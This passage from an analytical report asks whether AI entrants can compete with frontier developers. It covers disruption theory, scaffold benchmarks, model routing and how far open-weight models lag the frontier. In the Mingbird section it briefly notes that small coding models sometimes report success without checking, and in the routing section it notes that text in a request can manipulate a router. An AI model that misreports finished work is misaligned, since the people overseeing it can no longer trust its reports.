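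*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) attributes at least 57 per cent of the gap between established firms and new entrants to cannibalization, up from 51 per cent in the draft. Established firms were slower to adopt the new drive even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals and could adopt it at a substantially lower cost.

This supports part of Christensen's theory. Established firms held back from something they were able to do, and the separate ventures in the simulation closely resemble the separate units he recommended. But Christensen described managers whose customers and budgets led them to neglect the new market, whereas Igami's firms know exactly what is coming and delay because a new sale is worth less to them when it replaces an old one. For such firms, waiting may be the right decision.

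We can't use the model to measure how often managers misjudged the new drives, because Igami assumed that all firms correctly foresaw demand. If some firms failed to see that small drives would become popular, the model attributes their delay to something else. The 57 per cent figure therefore depends on assuming away a large part of what Christensen described.

The established firms' cost advantage also depends on which costs are counted. In the draft, an established firm paid less than half as much as a newcomer to start making 3.5-inch drives. But a newcomer's cost included the price of entering the industry, most of which it could recover by selling the business. The remainder was less than a third of what an established firm paid, and Igami suggests that newcomers might have been better at the innovation itself. That would be compatible with Henderson's finding that established aligner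 makers got less out of their research than newcomers did.

Some firms survived despite being late. At the peak, seven established firms and ten newcomers were making 3.5-inch drives. By 1998, four of the established firms and three of the newcomers were left.

### Thirty-six technologies

Disk drives are a single, unusually turbulent industry. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) tested the theory on seven markets: electric lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, display monitors, music recording and painkillers. It included all 36 basic technologies ever sold in these markets, whether or not they succeeded. Its lighting records begin with the first light bulbs, and it followed each technology for about fifty years on average.

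To avoid circular definitions, they classified each technology by how it performed when it first went on sale, using one main measure for each market, such as light produced per watt for lamps or image sharpness for monitors. They called a new technology's arrival a lower attack if it was worse than the dominant technology by that measure, and an upper attack if it was better. Lower attacks are the kind of entry that Christensen warned about.

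They also distinguished technology disruption from firm disruption, which people often confuse. Technology disruption happens when the new technology overtakes the old one on the main measure. Firm disruption happens when a company that uses the new technology gains a larger market share than the biggest company using the leading old one. The first can happen without the second. For example, ordinary incandescent bulbs continued to dominate sales for decades after other lamps had surpassed them in efficiency.

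Several of Christensen's claims did badly:

- He had written that newcomers led the industry every time a disruptive technology appeared. Established firms introduced 53 per cent of the technologies that made a lower attack.
- He had described these technologies as cheaper. At launch, 88 per cent of them cost more than the dominant technology.
- He had treated newcomers as the main danger. Established firms caused 50 per cent of technology disruptions and 62 per cent of firm disruptions. Newcomers making a lower attack caused only 8 per cent and 25 per cent.

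Sood and Tellis then fitted a hazard model, which estimates the chance that something will happen in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. A new technology was less likely to bring down the leading firm if a newcomer introduced it or if it made a lower attack. It was more likely to do so if it was cheaper than the old one, as Christensen would expect, but few new technologies were cheaper. Their 2011 article of the same title reports the same main findings.

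The percentages are based on very few events. Sood and Tellis found that 22 per cent of their 36 technologies, or about eight, brought down a leading firm. Newcomers making a lower attack accounted for a quarter of these cases, or about two, so one or two more would have changed their share considerably.

Lower attacks in general look more dangerous than the headline figures suggest. Sood and Tellis report that 14 per cent of all the technologies caused firm disruption through a lower attack, which is about five of the eight cases. About five of the 17 technologies that made a lower attack therefore brought down a leading firm, compared with about three of the other 19. The hazard model gives the opposite result after allowing for price, the type of firm and the rate of improvement. Eight cases are too few to make either result conclusive. It is safer to conclude that inferior products sometimes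 brought down the market leader, but that the company selling them was often already in the industry.

A more serious limitation for this report is that the study leaves out new arrangements of existing parts. Sood and Tellis define a technology by its scientific principle, so all magnetic storage, from floppy disks to hard disks, counts as one technology. Every change of size in Christensen's disk-drive history therefore happens within a single technology and isn't counted as an attack. Sood and Tellis call changes in how parts fit together "design innovations" and equate these with Henderson and Clark's architectural innovations. They excluded them because there were hundreds. The study therefore doesn't test Henderson and Clark's theory, and the same rule would exclude a newcomer that combined existing AI models and tools in a new way.

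Christensen's supporters could also object that Sood and Tellis classified new technologies by performance alone. Christensen and colleagues hold that whether an innovation is disruptive depends on which customers a firm chooses to sell to and how the established firms make their money. Under Sood and Tellis's method, a new monitor that was less sharp than the old kind would count as a lower attack even if its maker sold it to the old kind's main customers, which Christensen would not call disruptive. The objection is reasonable, but a test that took the seller's strategy into account would need a rule for identifying disruptive strategies before the result is known, and critics say the theory lacks one.

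Old and new technologies often coexisted, and in four cases the lead in performance switched more than once. In lighting, two kinds of lamp repeatedly overtook each other. *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021), the American Marketing Association's summary of later research, describes a dilemma for newcomers as well. Selling to a small niche may avoid a reaction from established firms, but targeting the mass market will provoke one.

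### Christensen's own cases

In 2006 Christensen replied to his critics that statistical measures were too blunt to capture what happens in a firm, and that detailed case histories showed the theory at work in one industry after another. He has a point, because King and Tucci could see which firms entered a market but not what their managers thought. However, researchers can choose case histories that fit the theory.

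Andrew King, who co-wrote the disk-drive study, and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (*MIT Sloan Management Review*, 2015). They used all 77 examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, Christensen and Michael Raynor's *The Innovator's Solution*. For each example, they questioned at least one expert, such as a historian of the industry, and did not mention disruptive innovation until the end. They questioned 79 experts in all (82 according to King's 2017 *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*), more than half of them academics.

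King and Baatartogtokh asked whether each case had four elements that they took from Christensen and Raynor's own description of the theory.

| Element | Cases that had it | A case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) | Local butchers, whose tools hadn't changed for decades when large meatpackers replaced them |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) | Hand-drawn animation, which lost out to computers because it cost too much |
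| Established firms were able to respond | 47 (61%) | Postal services, which lacked the skills and freedom to compete with email providers |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 (62%) | Business lenders, for whom credit scoring was a help |

Only seven cases, or 9 per cent, had all four elements. Salesforce, QuickBooks and Amazon were among the good matches. The scoring favoured the theory, since King and Baatartogtokh counted an element as present if the experts on a case disagreed. Christensen and Raynor had also chosen the cases to illustrate their idea.

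Seven out of 77 sounds damning, but any list of four conditions will produce a low number if one of them is rare. It is more useful to ask whether the elements tend to occur together, as they should if each helps to bring about the next. The following arithmetic is not King and Baatartogtokh's. If the four elements had nothing to do with one another, the number of cases with all of them would be about

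77 × (53/77) × (17/77) × (47/77) × (48/77) ≈ 4.5

The actual number was seven. If each case independently had the same 5.8 per cent chance of meeting all four conditions, seven or more of the 77 would do so about one time in six. The conditions occurred together slightly more often than we would expect if they were unrelated, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The calculation can't show that the theory is wrong. With so few cases, it could miss a real connection of moderate strength. Of the 17 cases with overshoot, seven (41 per cent) also had the other three elements, compared with about 26 per cent expected by chance. The sample is also unsuitable for measuring the connection, because it includes only cases that Christensen and Raynor regarded as disruptions. A proper test would include industries in which newcomers with simple, cheap products failed, and would compare how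 often established firms fell with and without overshoot.

The study does show that the books' own examples are poor evidence for the full chain of causes. Overshoot has the least support. It was missing in 60 of the 77 cases, even though Christensen and Raynor thought it happened in almost every industry and allowed newcomers to enter. King and Baatartogtokh expected to find it often in computing, but their experts said it was uncommon even there. Customers tended to find uses for faster machines, and some firms used the extra power to make their products easier for beginners.

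### What the defenders said

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto who has also written about disruption, thought the count of seven was unfair. In the Digitopoly blog post *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, he argued that the theory applies only where established firms were steadily improving, so the 24 cases without such improvement should be dropped. He regarded overshoot as a "sideshow", because a firm that serves its customers perfectly well could still lose to a disruptive newcomer. He also wanted a stricter definition of failure than floundering, which King and Baatartogtokh had explained to the experts as losing a significant share of the market.

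Baatartogtokh replied that Christensen had discussed overshoot at length and used it to explain why established firms ignore parts of their market. Without overshoot, the theory does not explain where the newcomer's opening comes from. He seems right about Christensen's theory as published, though Gans may be right that a simpler theory would be better. They disagree partly because the claim one defends differs slightly from the claim the other attacks.

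Gans's stricter definition of failure would probably have made the theory look worse, since fewer firms suffer a devastating blow than lose some market share. He also accepted that the cases as a whole do not fully support the theory.

The magazine published more responses in 2016, including ones from Bienenstock, Zuckerman and Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. He also counted more than forty academic articles that had already tested or challenged the theory. His first objection doesn't help the theory much, because adding elements could hardly increase the number of cases that fit all of them. His objection about the number of experts is stronger, because many judgements must have depended on one person's memory or opinion. King and Baatartogtokh admit that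 some judgements may be mistaken, but they doubt that a few errors would change the result.

Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer, called the 9 per cent figure meaningless. He wrote that Christensen offered a way to tell which initially inferior products are likely to take a leader's customers, and never set out to explain every reason that a successful business declines. Ezra Zuckerman, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, asked whether both sides had emphasised the wrong part of the theory.

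King and Baatartogtokh offered other explanations for the fall of established firms. Some were already in trouble because of old commitments, like the American steel companies that had promised expensive pensions and health care. In at least 40 per cent of the cases, changes such as new railways had given large producers a bigger advantage, so only a few firms, old or new, could survive.

In at least 30 per cent of the cases, newcomers may have won largely because there were so many of them. Suppose that five established firms and 95 newcomers each try a different way of selling books online, and that every attempt has the same chance of turning out best. A newcomer will win 95 per cent of the time. Looking back, people will want to know what the established firms did wrong, though they may have done nothing wrong. In any industry that is cheap to enter, a large number of attempts can displace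 an established firm even if no single newcomer is better than it is.

### Can the theory predict anything?

If Bienenstock is right that the theory is a way to spot dangerous products, its forecasts are the best evidence of whether it works. Some have been poor. In 1995, Christensen and his colleague Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive makers were ignoring 1.8-inch drives just as they had ignored earlier small sizes. Gary Marks, a vice president at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, and Christensen and Bower replied that he was making the error they had warned about. Twenty years later, the larger 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the market and nobody made 1.8-inch ones.

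In 2003, Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging. But radiation imaging improved quickly, and magnetic resonance imaging followed. Ultrasound ended up in specialised uses such as prenatal care. Christensen also expected the iPhone to fail. According to King, he later decided that it had disrupted personal computers rather than other phones.

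King and Baatartogtokh chose these examples to make a point, so the examples are no more representative than the cases in Christensen's books. They do show that an old technology can improve too, and that the theory gives no reliable way to tell when the new one will catch up.

Another example comes from a business school case that Christensen co-wrote. A start-up planned a thin camera about the size of a credit card and hoped that large manufacturers would ignore it. One of them noticed, brought out a better camera and drove the start-up from the market.

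The best evidence for the theory would be a set of forecasts that someone made with it and then checked. Raynor's study of new businesses at the chipmaker Intel comes closest. King describes it as a comparison of what Intel could already do, what each new business proposed to sell, and whether it succeeded. He allows that it might support the idea that firms do better with sustaining innovations than with others, which is half of Christensen's argument. The other half is that outsiders succeed with the products that established firms handle badly, and a study of ventures inside one company can't test that.

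## How much can scaffolding add to an existing model?

The industrial studies can't show whether a new arrangement of AI parts works as well as frontier developers' products. An entrant that uses somebody else's model has to add something of its own, and a better scaffold is the cheapest addition. In 2026, several research groups measured how much scaffolds contribute by changing the software around a fixed model. Their estimates range from almost nothing to 28 percentage points.

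### One task, step by step

Suppose a company's website produces an empty invoice whenever a customer's name contains an accent. A programmer reports the fault to a coding agent, which is a model inside a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model the report, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a search function, a file editor and a program that runs tests. The model returns a plan to find the code that writes invoices, reproduce the fault, correct it and run the tests. The scaffold stores the plan and includes it in each later request to the model.

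The model next requests a search of the code for "invoice". The scaffold runs the search and returns the results, perhaps only the first fifty lines, since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The model then requests a change to one line. The scaffold makes the change and runs the tests, and one fails. The scaffold returns the error message, the model proposes a different change, and this time the tests pass. If the model had reported success after its first attempt, a well-designed scaffold would still have run the tests and continued the loop, while a poorly designed one would have stopped.

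Such checks matter most for weak models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models small enough to run on a laptop. These models often stop before they have produced the file, repeat one action until time runs out, or report success without checking. On 18 tasks with four open-weight models, Mingbird averaged 0.886 out of 1, while three other scaffolds averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. Switching off five of its six completion checks lowered its score by about 0.15 on a separate set of tasks. Wang and Huang built both the scaffold and the tasks, which may have raised its scores, although Mingbird also came first or tied for first in all three parts of an independent test.

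### Large differences: GAIA and AgencyBench

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 139 of the questions, using three scaffolds. The simplest was a loop in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. The second called the same model to plan, act and review in separate roles. The third asked for a complete plan, then started afresh to carry it out. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts at each question, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

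Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied most with the scaffold. On the harder questions, it was right 56 per cent of the time in the simple loop and 84 per cent of the time in the scaffold with a reviewer. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points on the same questions. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most. The simple loop made about 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6 to 9 for the others. When an attempt hit an error, the simple loop still reached the right answer 38 per cent of the time, compared with 57 and 51 per cent for the others.

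The 28-point figure needs several caveats. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, so a separate planning step may have replaced planning that the models would normally do themselves. The tools also differed. The simple loop had a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had web search and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, Opus gained about as much from one structured scaffold as from the other, so some of the benefit could come from the tools and not from the planning or reviewing. A software fault also ruined many of the Anthropic runs. Opus's gap is 28 points without those runs and 14 if they count as failures. The larger figure is fair only if the fault affected easy and hard questions equally, which it may not have done, because it arose when the models fetched web pages.

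*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long projects, such as building a board game from scratch, averaging about 90 tool calls. It compared scaffolds on ten of these projects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8 out of 100 in the researchers' own scaffold and 71.3 in Anthropic's, a gain of 20.5 points. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 33.6 to 44.2 with the same change. Kimi K2 Thinking, another open-weight model, did best in the researchers' scaffold and scored 5.9 points lower in Anthropic's and 12.8 lower in OpenAI's. The researchers suspect that developers had tuned some models to particular scaffolds. With only ten projects, though, two or three lucky runs could move an average by several points.

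### Small differences: repairing and speeding up software

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks from real projects. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 solved about 96 per cent of the tasks in all three scaffolds, and Kimi K3 solved between 96.0 and 97.7 per cent, but Inkling solved 84.1 per cent in Pi and 91.6 per cent in OpenCode.

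Dan and colleagues also found that the choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3 per cent of the variance in results (how much they differ from run to run), the choice of model for 2.7 per cent and task difficulty for 32 per cent. The scaffold made more difference to cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the fragments of text by which companies bill for models) per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

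In another October 2026 experiment, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues deliberately introduced 65 slowdowns into online systems made of many small programs and asked agents to fix them. An agent's score was the percentage of the lost speed that it recovered. The experiment tested three models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each slowdown, for a total of 1,755 runs. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 12.7 points and Qwen3.7-Max beat it by 9.3, and neither result is likely to be chance. The scaffolds' averages were within 3.3 points of one another, which could easily be chance.

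In nearly half of the failed runs, the agent wrote working code that did not make the system faster. The researchers then gave one combination, Qwen in Claude Code, a tool that measures where a system spends its time. Its score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, higher than any of the nine original combinations. On a hotel-booking system, Qwen had twice repaired the wrong part and scored zero. With the tool, it identified a shared database as the cause and recovered 88.8 per cent of the lost speed. The researchers ran the test with the tool only once, but the result suggests that a scaffold adds more by giving the model information it lacked than by rearranging the same steps.

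### Why the results disagree

Two more experiments help explain the disagreement. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reports the first, argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model. The researchers ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 programming tasks in three scaffolds: a bare one with no retries or checks, a better one and a full one. Each model scored 8.5 to 13 points higher in the full scaffold than in the bare one, whereas the models differed by at most 5 points in any one scaffold. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

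The second, Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), compared three finished products, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with seven models, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13 per cent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best.

The table shows the same measure for all six experiments, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. The scores are not fully comparable across tests.

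| Test | Scaffolds compared | Gap within one model |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, harder questions | Three designs with unequal tools | 6 to 28 points |
| AgencyBench, 10 projects | The researchers', Anthropic's and OpenAI's | 1 to 24 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Bare, improved and full | 8.5 to 13 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, 445 tasks | Three finished products | 2 to 9 points |
| Speeding up slow systems | Three finished products | 4 to 8 points |
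| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Three finished products | 1 to 7.5 points |

Much of the pattern seems to depend on how good the weakest scaffold is. A model gains a lot when it moves from a bare loop to a decent scaffold, and usually little when it moves from one decent scaffold to another. In Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, though Claude Code has far more tools and instructions. A poor connection between scaffold and test can lower scores greatly. In a study Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a full one. The largest gap in Liu and Han's larger set, 9 points, coincided with replies that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue.

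The scaffold's measured importance also depends on how much the models differ. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models because they were closely matched, so the scaffold was bound to look important by comparison. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public results from models of very different strength on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. Across all the results, the model accounted for 53 per cent of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 38 per cent. But 93 of the 111 models had appeared in only one scaffold, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Among the 35 results in which models and scaffolds overlapped, the shares were 81 per cent for the model, 14 per cent for the scaffold and 5 per cent for the particular pairing. Because so few results overlapped, the scaffold's share could plausibly lie between 2 and 39 per cent.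 On another test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88, 8 and 4 per cent.

Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. A model that already solves 96 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro V2 can't gain 28 points, but Opus had plenty of room to improve on GAIA's harder questions.

Finally, the studies' statistics measure different things. Starace's 28 points is the largest gap among ten combinations of model and difficulty level. Dan and colleagues' 0.3 per cent is a share of all the variation in whether individual runs succeed, most of which comes from the tasks and from luck. Even a large effect looks small by that measure. Suppose one scaffold solves 56 per cent of tasks and another solves 84 per cent, with equal numbers of runs. The average success rate is 70 per cent, and the variance of a yes-or-no result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each scaffold is 0.14 from the average, so the scaffold accounts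 for 0.14² = 0.0196, or about 9 per cent of the variance, even though a 28-point improvement would be worth a great deal to a customer.

We can also convert Dan and colleagues' figures to Bulut's measure by leaving out the variance due to tasks and luck. The model, the scaffold and the pairing of the two together account for about 3.3 per cent of the total variance. Of that, about 80 per cent comes from the model, 9 per cent from the scaffold and 11 per cent from the pairing, which is close to what Bulut found. The conversion is rough because the two analyses use different scales, but it suggests that the model matters several times as much as the choice among decent scaffolds, unless the models are nearly equal.

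### Can the incumbent use the same scaffold?

A scaffold helps an entrant catch up only if the incumbent can't use an equally good one. On AgencyBench, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2 scored 54.4 in Anthropic's scaffold, while Opus 4.5 scored 50.8 in the researchers' scaffold. But Opus scored 71.3 in Anthropic's scaffold. That scaffold also raised Opus's score by about twice as much as GLM-4.6's, so Opus's lead over GLM-4.6 grew from 17.2 points to 27.1.

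A frontier model doesn't always beat another model that uses the same scaffold. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, GLM-5.1 scored 2.5 points below GPT-5.4 with the bare scaffold and 2 points above it with the full one, although with two runs of 100 tasks the reversal could be chance. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models and seven scaffolds, and its results are mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. They did by one measure of success, but when only full marks counted, there was almost no relationship between a model's strength and its dependence on the scaffold.

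An entrant would struggle to keep a general-purpose scaffold to itself. Competitors can read and copy the open-source ones, and mini-SWE-agent is only a 100-line program, according to its developers. Models can also improve scaffolds. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which measures how well they do this, Claude Opus 5 came first of five models, and the open-weight Kimi K3 was statistically level with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An entrant can therefore automate some of this work, but so can a frontier developer, which may have a better model for it. The improvements made in the benchmark carried over only partly to other models.

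That partial transfer gives entrants a possible advantage, because a scaffold that suits one model well is harder to copy. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold and found that the best scaffold for a model depended on the task. One pairing, the openJiuwen scaffold with a Kimi model, led on all three tests, though each task had only one counted run. Further training can fit a model more closely to its scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another. The coding company Cursor has trained a model inside its own scaffold, but frontier developers can do the same with stronger models.

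Entrants may have a better chance with tools for a particular trade. The dentists' software firm described earlier could connect its model to appointment calendars and patients' records, much as the researchers connected Qwen to a tool that showed where time was spent. A frontier developer could build those connections too, but it may not think the dental market is worth the effort.

### Several models in one product

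An entrant can also use routing, which sends each request to the cheapest of several models likely to answer it well. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which "judges" rate thousands of models on qualities such as accuracy and legal knowledge, and a router uses the ratings to choose among them. They expect it to beat any single general model and to give small developers a way into the market. Several of them work for Martian, a routing company, and they argue for the approach more than they test it.

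Routing mostly saves money. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, 2026) reports published savings of 50 to 80 per cent, with accuracy equal to a frontier model's at the upper end. Improvements in quality are smaller. *Brick* (2026) describes a router over three models that was 1.96 points more accurate than the best of them, at lower cost and in less than half the time. That was 24 per cent of the gain possible with a perfect router, which implies that perfect routing would have added about eight points.

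Routing can reduce a frontier developer's revenue even when its model remains the best. Suppose a frontier model costs 20 cents per request and a small open-weight model costs 1 cent. A customer with 100 requests pays $20 if they all go to the frontier model. If a router sends the 80 easiest to the small model, the customer pays $4.80, of which the frontier developer receives $4. The developer has lost 80 per cent of its revenue from that customer, who still depends on it for the hardest requests.

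The router has to identify which requests are easy. Elbakoury warns that good average performance can hide poor service to one group of users, that text within a request can manipulate the router, and that its estimates go out of date. Frontier developers can also route easy requests to their own small models. They have less reason to use a competitor's, so an independent router has a wider choice of models. But if a cautious developer withholds its best model, an independent router can't use it.

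### From the scaffold into the model

*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces several techniques that began in scaffolding, the software around a model, and later became part of the model itself.

An early example is AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It used one neural network to suggest moves, another to estimate who was winning, and a search procedure to look ahead. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged the two networks into one and learned without any human games. After 72 hours of training, it beat AlphaGo, which had trained for months, by 100 games to 0. Some of the improvement came from the merger, since a single network could learn patterns useful for both jobs.

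The change that matters most for today's products began when users found that language models gave better answers if told to work step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to do this without being told. Any company could add the instruction to its scaffold, but it no longer gave anyone an advantage once the model worked step by step by default.

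Something similar has happened with document retrieval. Many companies use software that finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Researchers at Ant Group designed OneGen, a single model that both finds the documents and writes the answer, and Cohere trained its Command R models to work with retrieval software. CSET also gives an example from safety research, in which researchers at the Center for AI Safety learned to locate concepts such as honesty inside a model and to strengthen or weaken them from outside while it ran. They later used this technique to train "circuit breakers" into models, which interrupt harmful output while reducing helpfulness only slightly.

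When developers train a technique into a model, they capture the benefit, and an entrant with only a scaffold may lose its advantage at the next release. But frontier developers aren't the only companies that train models. In November 2024, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek announced R1, an open-weight model that, like o1, worked step by step, and that beat o1 on two mathematics tests. Alibaba followed about a week later. Entrants can therefore regain these techniques through open-weight models, after a delay.

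Researchers disagree about how much of the scaffold's work models will take over. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, reports that developers are increasingly training models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues doubt that better models will make the scaffold unnecessary, and point out that as Anthropic's models improved, the company redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them. Both may be right about different parts of the scaffold. Training can teach a model to plan or to check its work, which Mingbird has to enforce from outside for small models. But software will still have to fetch information that training can't provide, such as which appointments are free on Thursday or whether a test has just failed.

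## How close are open-weight models to the frontier, and will entrants keep getting them?

An entrant without its own frontier model has to build on someone else's, and its scaffold loses value as developers train the same techniques into their models. Its prospects therefore depend on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones (whose developers don't release the weights), and on whether companies keep publishing open-weight models.

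### Turning a score into a lag

A difference in test scores is hard to interpret, so researchers usually convert it into time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the simplest formula. If an open model comes out on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S, then

lag = D − T

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), came out in June 2026 and scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how much GLM-5.2 would have to improve to match Fable 5.

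The formula uses public release dates, so if a developer holds back a finished model for three months, the open models that later match it will look three months closer. They are closer for customers, who couldn't buy the closed model in the meantime, but the formula understates the developer's technical lead.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method that psychologists devised for comparing students who sit the same exam. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

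p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI fits capability and difficulty values to all the results and scales them so that each 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its April tests, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. CAISI put the lag at about eight months because DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August.

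### Estimates from 2026

CAISI repeated the exercise in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The research group Epoch AI keeps a dated record of its findings in *Open-weight models*. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests how well models can hack into computer systems, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Estimate | What the tests covered | Open model | Lag |
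|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | Five fields, including software and mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | A general index | The best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | Software, science, mathematics and hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Assembling furniture from photographs | Open models in general | About 7 months |
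| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Long simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months |

In the July CAISI and December AISI estimates, the lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the open model that matched it.

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier shows no clear trend. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven, and in December AISI judged that the gap had broadly held.

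Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the strongest open-weight model so far. Moonshot put it on sale in October and published the weights in November. It was almost level with the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, where the programmer Simon Willison reported that it scored 55, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and two above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In AISI's simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June that was not Anthropic's most capable.

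The same lag in months also covers a larger difference in ability than it did a year ago. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 the following April, a rise of eight points in more than eight months. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November 2026, a rise of 16 points in less than seven months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mowshowitz made this point in July in *On Kimi K3*, where he guessed that Moonshot's previous model was about six months behind.

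### Where tests flatter open models

Developers choose which results to publish. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as closed models that were two months old, whereas CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, found a lag of eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot ran all of these tests at maximum effort, a setting at which Kimi K3 typically uses many more tokens than its competitors do on similar tests.

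Public tests also tend to show a smaller gap than private ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the public set of software faults described earlier, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 in CAISI's evaluation. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 42 and 78. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Public questions may be in a model's training data, and developers have good reason to train their models for the tests that customers look at. Some public tests have also become too easy to distinguish between the models. GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview all scored at least 95 per cent on CAISI's three sets of mathematics problems.

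Private tests have weaknesses too. PortBench's margin of error for GLM-5.2 is about 4.5 points either way, and CAISI ran its agent tests in a plain loop with a fixed budget. AgencyBench showed that some Chinese models lose several points in a scaffold that doesn't suit them, so an entrant that tuned its scaffold might get more out of GLM-5.2 than CAISI did. A lag of eight months is probably near the top of the plausible range for general work.

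The gap is wider on long tasks. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on short hacking exercises but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that Sonnet 4.5 was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that open models lack some of the general ability that lets closed ones handle unfamiliar situations.

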